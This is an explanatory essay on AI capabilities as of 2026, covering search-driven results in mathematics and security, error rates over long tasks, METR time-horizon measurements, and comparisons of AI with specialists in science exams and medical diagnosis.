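AI has also helped people solve dozens of historical ciphers. Even a simple cipher, in which each letter stands for another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. But a codebreaker doesn't have to try them all, because a half-right key produces fragments of words. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reports that an engineer, Carter Church, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked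 most of the list since mid-September.

Finding security flaws is another huge search, because a large program has far more possible sequences of operations than anyone can check by hand. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

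AI's contribution varies by program. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that AI accounts for most of this year's increase in disclosed flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used tools for internet connections. AI is credited with only a small share of the increase for Firefox and Microsoft's products. Disclosures of more serious flaws have generally increased less than those of minor ones, which suggests that some of AI's advantage comes from finding problems that experts wouldn't have spent much time on.

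### Is AI mathematics just brute force?

*AI大战数学家，谁是赢家？* (2026), a commentary in China's Economic Daily (经济日报), describes AI's success in mathematics as brute force, or computation without understanding. It argues that a theorem found by enumeration teaches people little even if correct. The commentary also reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed an open letter about the risks of solving problems this way. They were responding to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

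These results can't be brute force in the strict sense. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took between 1 and 20 million pieces of text. A proof with 100 steps and two options at each has about 10³⁰ possible routes. A model that tried them blindly would almost never finish, so it must have chosen its steps well. The amount of search varies a lot, however. OpenAI's model worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and Baker estimates in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that the computing cost millions of dollars.

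In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author made a more careful version of the criticism in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026). They argued that AI's results are generally either counterexamples, which are single objects that disprove a general claim, or applications of known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them. They acknowledged that both require some creativity, but wrote that AI was "weak at building any deep and sustained new theory".

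A preference for counterexamples would make sense if AI relied on search, because a program can often check a candidate quickly. Gowers, a Fields medallist, noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved by then had ended in counterexamples. But he also showed that "counterexample" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. One could restate this as finding a counterexample to the claim that, for every number N, some odd number above N is not such a sum. Nobody would call Vinogradov's theorem a counterexample, so a count of counterexamples depends on how one classifies the results.

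In later counts, most AI results in mathematics were not counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. In the six months to December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, many of them by AI or with its help. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

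Schneier's claim about new theory is harder to test. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out, an important step towards the Riemann hypothesis. But according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is close to what Schneier described. The mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his own techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the solutions "deeply creative".

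Some AI work does seem to contain new ideas. Moshkovitz saw a strange new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's papers could use them elsewhere. Nobody has counted how often AI develops new theory, or how often people do. The best mathematicians may do more than combine known ideas, but most human papers also apply known methods, and Sauer repeats a saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing.

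### Where more search stops helping

Faster computers help as little with chess as with the travelling salesman problem. A thousandfold increase in speed would let a chess program look only about two more moves ahead without pruning, or four with the best possible pruning. In such large search spaces, more attempts help only if they lead to a better method.

Search also needs a fast and reliable way to check candidates. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is correct, and a checking program accepts every correct candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. For each correct candidate that passes, about 100 wrong ones also pass, and someone has to sort them out. Generating ten times as many candidates produces ten times as many correct ones, but also ten times as much sorting. AI can find thousands of possible bugs in a program more easily than it can find a good business plan because running the program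 may confirm a bug in seconds, while people may need years to find out whether a business plan works.

Better checking can make a task suitable for search. A system that can check its own proofs, for example, can discard bad ones without taking up a mathematician's time. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, completing the work Vinogradov had begun. The proof eventually ran to more than 500 pages, and mathematicians were still unsure about it years later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a computer had verified it by 10 November 2026. By then, AI had become good at translating ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check. In September, a team of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November Anthropic could do this in 30 hours.

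Slow or costly trials are another obstacle. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model more efficiently, and they must retrain it to test each idea. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 attempts by 18 AI models. The best, Claude Fable 5, had closed about 41% of the gap between the starting point and the human record after one day, and 81.7% after nearly nine days. No other model came close. More time helped, but people still held the record. In medicine a single trial can take years, so even an AI with excellent ideas can't test many of them.

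### Can experts with the same tools keep up?

Some experts have caught up by using AI in their own searches. Elkies had helped set the elliptic curve rank record of 29, which Claude broke. In October 2026 he, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li found a curve of rank at least 32, and theHigherGeometer (2026) announced that they "have the record again". Quanta Magazine counts their search as AI-assisted.

Players of *TIS-100*, a game about writing tiny programs for an imaginary machine, had spent a decade improving the best scores. The game scores each program on its speed and on how many instructions and processors it uses. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 AI models the manual, but not the players' best scores, and one attempt of 10 to 45 minutes at each of 55 puzzles. On 18 puzzles, the models found programs with combinations of scores that no player had achieved, including three outright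 speed records, but they added nothing new on the other 37. Within days, players had improved most of the models' programs.

Experts can also notice things that a search wasn't designed to find. In 2025 five mathematicians used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which writes programs and repeatedly improves them, to search for unusually complicated structures in the ways of shuffling a pack of cards. One of the mathematicians saw that the resulting program became much shorter when the number of cards was a power of two. This led the group to a pattern of high-dimensional cubes that, according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had noticed in 50 years.

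In The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers attributes the human advantage to a "nose", the sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere or should be abandoned. When Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, settled a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method in 2025, he had to supply that judgment himself. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs, and Ryu picked out the correct parts and gave them back to it. A year later, OpenAI's model needed no such help on most of the problems it solved, so AI has evidently acquired some of this skill.

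Baker still has dozens of problems that publicly available models can't solve, and he says it would be easy to invent harder ones. But he would like to solve these problems himself, so they show that AI has limits without showing that experts do better.

In chess, the advantage of combining people with machines didn't last. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were especially good at deciding which positions the computers should examine. Chess programs have since become so strong that even a grandmaster can rarely improve on their moves.

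## How long can AI work on a task before errors stop it?

A chess program can play a weak move and still win, but one wrong step can ruin a long calculation. In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that this makes language models unfit for long tasks. Every piece of text that a model writes has some chance, e, of taking it off every path to a correct answer. If that chance is the same at each step and the model can never find its way back, its chance of still being right after n steps is

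(1 − e)ⁿ

A model that is 99.9% reliable at each step would get through 100 steps about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 tries.

The formula would also apply to a bookkeeper who made a mistake in one entry in a thousand and never checked their work. Bookkeepers get through far more than a thousand entries because they check their totals and correct the errors they find.

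### Catching errors

A model that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and fix the line. Suppose it gets 1% of its steps wrong. Without repairs, it would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 tries. If it notices and fixes 99 of every 100 mistakes, only one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and it would succeed about 90% of the time.

Voting also helps. If a model tries each step three times and takes the majority answer, a mistake gets through only when at least two tries are wrong. With a 1% error rate, the chance of that is

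3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. The model then completes 1,000 steps about 74% of the time, and with five tries per step about 99% of the time. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that engineers could build reliable machines from unreliable parts in much the same way. But the calculation assumes that the tries fail independently. A model that misunderstands its instructions may misunderstand them every time, and then the vote is unanimous and wrong.

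*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the need for human judgment in autonomous AI, notes that asking a model to reconsider its answers can also make correct ones wrong. For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and then corrects three wrong answers but changes five right ones to wrong, its score falls to 88. Some experiments hide this problem by letting the model stop as soon as its answer matches the answer key, which the model wouldn't have in real work.

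LeCun's formula can even be too optimistic, because a model reads its own earlier text and can be misled by it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which researchers gave models all the knowledge and plans they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Models that answered without a chain of thought made mistakes more often once they had already made some. But Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned before each answer. A change in how language models work can therefore keep their error rate from climbing.

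### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

In June 2025, Apple researchers used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move the models wrote. Models that reason before answering solved small towers but began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. As the puzzles became too hard for them, the models also wrote less reasoning. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic weakness in how the models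 reason.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied within days that the test didn't distinguish between solving a puzzle and writing out a very long answer. It reports that several models did very well when asked for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. This was a preliminary test, and the models may have remembered the program, which appears in many textbooks. They evidently knew the method, but they could still make mistakes when carrying out a long series of steps, as people do in long division.

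The reply also pointed out that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a puzzle with a much shorter solution may require searching among possible moves. This could explain why models made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at puzzles with shorter solutions.

Another objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also notes, some of Apple's versions had no solution. The rules make it impossible to get six or more pairs across in a boat for three, so we can learn nothing about the models from those failures. The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, and the result for that puzzle still holds.

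Apple's researchers had a good answer to the complaint about length, which was that the models went wrong while they still had plenty of room to write. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

But a small, steady error rate would produce nearly the same pattern. If a model got 1% of its moves wrong and never recovered, it would solve the puzzle with seven disks 28% of the time, with eight disks 8% of the time, and with ten disks about once in 29,000 tries. Plotted against the number of disks, these success rates seem to collapse suddenly, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A steady error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles.

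If slips were the main problem, catching them should solve it. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle with all 1,048,575 moves correct. Each call to the language model covered a single move. It gave the model the position of the disks, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because confused answers often have these faults. It repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes.

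Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. The wrong answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

If p is 99% and k is 3, the chance of error on each move is about one in a million, which leaves only a 34% chance of a perfect solution over a million moves. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to 99%. Since each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate about a hundredfold, much longer tasks need only slightly larger leads.

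The run shows that errors in individual steps don't have to stop a system made of language models. But people had supplied the rule and divided the work into a million tiny pieces in advance, so the run doesn't show that the system could plan a long project. Few jobs come with these things already done, and an ordinary program could have solved this one in a second.

### How METR measures long tasks

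METR wouldn't count the Hanoi run as a long task. It considers a thousand separate one-hour problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. It is interested in work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

In 2026 METR's collection had 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. Usually about four people tried each task, with bonuses for speed or success. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people needed one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no valid measured times, so METR used an expert's estimate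 for those.

An AI agent then tries each task about six times. METR fits a curve to its results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, and p is the agent's chance of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right side equals zero, so log₂ t = α/β. The horizon is measured in human time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours.

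*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and to better adaptation to mistakes, reasoning and tool use. One would expect the first two if models were escaping LeCun's formula.

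The horizon has since grown faster. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and the trend continued, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a human work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

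The estimates for individual models are uncertain. In early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval was wide because METR's collection had too few tasks left that were hard for the model. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. The figures for how long the longest tasks take people are also mostly guesses. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, which was one reason to add longer tasks.

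Small choices in the analysis matter more when a model solves nearly every task. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The choice of people to time matters even more. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the people METR timed were faster or slower than usual by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about five to 28 hours. The doubling time would hardly change, because all the horizons would shift together. But it could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the published data can't rule out.

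A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on unseen tasks. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

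### Do AI agents have a half-life?

If an agent can do a day's work, why can't it do a second day's work and so complete a two-day task? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, and any failure is final. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life:

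p = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would need. If it has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This is LeCun's formula applied to minutes of human work instead of pieces of text.

In Ord's model, an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon, since an agent that completes one stretch of work 80% of the time completes three in a row about half the time. The 90% horizon is about a seventh as long as the 50% one, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%. If horizons double every four months, it takes about two years.

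The table compares Ord's curve with a METR-style curve for an agent with a two-hour horizon. For the METR-style curve, I assumed that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success.

| Task length for a person | METR-style curve | Ord's constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

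Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The curves are close for short tasks and differ mostly for long ones, where data was scarce.

Ord's ratio of 0.32 between the 80% and 50% horizons fits later models less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, and METR's later estimates of 55 and 20 minutes give 0.36. Both are near 0.32. But GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of 0.18. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and about an hour, a ratio of 0.07. A commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* observed that some models even did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours.

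Measurement error may explain part of this gap. Errors in the human completion times make the fitted curve too flat, and METR found that these errors bias the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well, because doing so would require a large number of very short tasks.

The distribution of failures is stronger evidence against a constant risk. METR reports that of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every attempt had a 50% chance of failing, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from particular tasks that it couldn't do, so trying again or voting wouldn't have helped much. Ord acknowledges that some tasks may carry a higher risk per minute than others, which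 would also make average success fall more slowly than his simple curve predicts.

People's success also falls more slowly than Ord's model predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, they would have succeeded about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord leaves the reason open. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the figures may combine strong and weak engineers, in which case the strong ones would keep the average up on long tasks after the weak ones had failed.

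### Tired people and full memories

People's error rates rise as they work. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a hand move around a clock face for two hours and report when it jumped twice as far as usual. After the first half hour they missed noticeably more of these. In a 2004 trial in intensive care units at a Boston hospital, junior doctors made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of at least 24 hours than on one with shorter shifts. People also need to sleep, and few can concentrate on hard problems for more than several hours a day.

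A language model doesn't get tired, so an agent can check its ten-thousandth file as carefully as its first. The difficulty is memory, because a long job produces far more text than the model can take in at once. Notes and summaries help, but a summary may leave out a detail that matters later. An agent can also gradually drift from its assigned task or build on its own earlier mistakes.

Engineers can reduce drift by starting a fresh copy of the model with only the instructions and the notes. People can't clear their heads so completely, but they learn as they work. After three months on a project, an engineer knows which parts break and why. The numbers inside a model normally stay the same while it works, so its information about the project is limited to what it can read.

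This may be why the experts overtook the agents when both had more time in the 2025 comparison on research engineering. The experts were already narrowly ahead after eight hours and had a twofold lead at 32 hours, though the 32 hours were a total over several attempts.

Newer agents make better use of long periods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Fable 5 roughly doubled its first day's progress over the following eight days. No people worked under the same conditions, so this doesn't show whether experts still gain more from each extra day.

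### Long projects in 2026

Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, in the programming language Zig. He grew tired of worrying about crashes, many of which came from mistakes in handling memory, so he decided to move Bun to Rust, a language that prevents many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days under his supervision. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, more than any engineer could read carefully in that time.

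Sumner organised the work to expose mistakes, using trial runs and adversarial review, in which some agents look for faults in the work of others (Willison, 2026). A port also suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can divide much of the work by file. In these respects, a port is closer to the Hanoi run than to designing a new program.

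Anthropic had an interest in a good result, because it owns Bun and Sumner used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. But Sumner writes that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, that it starts 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a version of Bun newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the new code is in use.

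Agents have managed other projects of this size. Cotra mentions a web browser, a compiler for the language C and a port of a large game, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they went well beyond what the agents' measured horizons suggested. All of these projects had very clear specifications.

METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an agent with a benchmark estimate of a full working day would reliably handle real tasks of about 15 minutes.

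Naam's benchmark figures are estimates converted from an index that combines many tests, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The two companies also measured horizons on their own work, which may be unusually hard. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that no model yet meets the standard for its employees. A program checks whether an agent has succeeded on a benchmark, but in an office the agent often has to work out for itself what success would be. If it gets that wrong at the start, the work can be useless even if every later step is correct.

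## Does AI know more than specialists?

AI has far more of some kinds of knowledge than specialists do and far less of others. *The Expertise Level* (Fulbright, 2022) separates what experts know, such as facts about their field and memories of past cases, from what they can do with it, such as analysing a new situation. It cites an estimate that an expert has at least 50,000 pieces of knowledge about the field, which take around 10,000 hours to acquire.

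Language models are trained on far more text than any specialist could read. But a model may still have less knowledge of one narrow subject than a specialist does. It may also be able to reproduce everything the textbooks say about a disease, yet fail to suggest that disease when a patient has it.

### Exam questions written by experts

Rein and colleagues (2023) developed GPQA, a graduate-level science test on which specialists scored 65% in their own subjects. Highly qualified people from other fields scored 34% on the same questions, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. They could search the whole web, but not use a language model, and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. A physicist with a search engine is therefore not much better than chance at hard chemistry questions, while a single model can answer the test's physics, chemistry and biology questions.

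Developers now mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the most carefully checked questions. People with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored about 70% on it. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% that December, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about 95% in April 2026. An audit cited by Margondai and colleagues found that the large majority of the Diamond questions are valid, so the scores are informative, but the test can barely measure further improvement.

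Humanity's Last Exam (2025) was meant to be a much harder test. It has about 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy. The first models to take it scored below 10%, and their stated confidence typically differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 57% without tools and 65% with tools such as web search.

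The developers published no human baseline for this exam. Nobody could answer more than a small part of it, so any current model would beat any single person on the whole test. But each question was written by a specialist who can answer it, and a model that scores 57% misses more than two in five questions.

Some of those misses are probably due to errors in the test. The developers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which favours questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated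 that published evidence contradicts the official answers to 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The exam's developers estimated about 18%.

### Depth in one field

Exams that cover every subject favour a system that has read about all of them. Luo and colleagues (2024) instead compared language models with specialists in one field, neuroscience. Both had to tell the genuine summary of a recent paper from a version with altered results. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63% of the time, and the fifth with the most expertise in the topic were right 66% of the time. The models averaged 81%. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the papers and found none. The models had apparently learned what neuroscience results tend to look like, which is closer to an expert's feel for the field than to remembering specific papers.

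*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared seven models with gastroenterologists from 17 major hospitals who had more than ten years of experience in the specialty. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, included a helpful diagnosis in its list of possibilities about 76% of the time. The gastroenterologists did so about 45% of the time, even though they could use search engines and other ordinary references. They had two weeks to answer online questionnaires of up to ten cases, and probably gave each case less thought than they would give a patient. Still, the cases were in their own specialty, and the model dates from 2024.

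### Working out what is wrong with a patient

In both of those tests, someone had already gathered the relevant information, but a doctor with a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft simulated this process and published the results in *Science* on 22 October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works.

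The hard cases are 304 real ones that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published because they were difficult and instructive. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order specific tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, but this gave away which lines of inquiry were wrong. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and judged that none leaked the diagnosis. Another model graded the diagnoses and counted one as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the true one.

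Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations* that the simulator's replies and the rules of the exercise partly determine when a model stops ordering tests, and that overall scores don't separate these influences from the model's own ability.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

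*顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026), describes a case from the paper in which this helped. The patient had weak legs, had been falling for months, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disease and ended with a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, suspected scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. Any leading model can describe scurvy when asked, so GPT-5 had the knowledge but failed to use it.

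Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 83% of the hard cases right, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Generalist physicians who could use textbooks and websites got 36%. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). References therefore added 14 points, less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between unaided physicians and MAI-DxO. They help far more when a doctor already suspects the right diagnosis.

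Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying models rather than the panel. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and 81.9% as a panel, though the panel also cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

### Are generalists the right comparison?

Of the physicians in the 2025 version, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had a median of 12 years of experience. They had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent about 12 minutes on each. The best physician got 41% right. In practice, a family doctor would send most of these patients to a specialist or a hospital team, but neither version of the study included any specialists.

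Nori and colleagues accept that nobody should expect one doctor to master the whole range of cases, and they leave open whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or whole hospitals. The right comparison depends on what care the patient would otherwise get, which is a generalist in a village with one doctor and a hospital team in a large city. Microsoft's scores don't show whether AI would do better than the team. But the patient would also have to reach the right specialist. The patient with scurvy might have seen a neurologist about the weak legs and a dentist about the teeth. With a system that covers every specialty, nobody has to know in advance which one the case belongs to.

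The emergency cases are a fairer comparison because emergency doctors have to deal with whatever comes in. MAI-DxO's lead in the simulation was smaller on these cases, at 33 points instead of 47, but still large. Every patient in the 2025 version was ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

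Another study has already used records from real emergency patients. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including these cases. Working from what the hospital knew when patients arrived, o1 gave the right or nearly right diagnosis for about two-thirds of them, while two experienced hospital doctors did so for about half. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Adam Rodman, one of the study's researchers, told NPR for *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the AI probably wouldn't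 have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

Naming the disease may also be the part of a doctor's job that suits AI best. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases, each presented in stages. All the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at listing the diseases a doctor should consider along the way. Doctors need that list early because they must rule out a dangerous disease even if it is unlikely.

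Outside medicine, OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, and professional graders compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In 2025 the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons, and that December OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. But each task came with the instructions and files needed to do it. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers shortened the instructions so that it had to work out more of the context itself.

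### Knowledge that AI lacks

A model can't have learned facts that nobody published. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared what medical journals said about 12 antidepressants with the files of the US drug regulator. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to be positive, but only 51% were positive in the files, which included trials that the manufacturers had never published. A model trained on every medical journal would have overestimated how well these drugs work, and so would a doctor who had read them all. Search tools can't correct this error until somebody releases the files.

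People reveal other private facts if someone asks. In one of Microsoft's cases, a hospital patient had secretly drunk hand sanitizer. The o3 model on its own named an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and MAI-DxO confirmed this for a total of $795. But a person can lie to an AI as easily as to a doctor, and neither has a way to look up the truth.

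In most jobs, AI's largest disadvantage against specialists is not knowing the local circumstances. METR compared how long outside contractors and a program's regular maintainers took to fix the same problems in it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. They were skilled engineers, so most of the difference presumably came from the maintainers' knowledge of the program. A newly hired expert starts with the same disadvantage as an AI agent, but overcomes it over the following months.

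Developers could let a model learn on the job by training it on each day's experience, but networks trained this way tend to lose older abilities as they gain new ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Agents rely on notes instead. These work well for facts someone thought to write down, but less well for what an employee picks up in passing, such as which customer always pays late.

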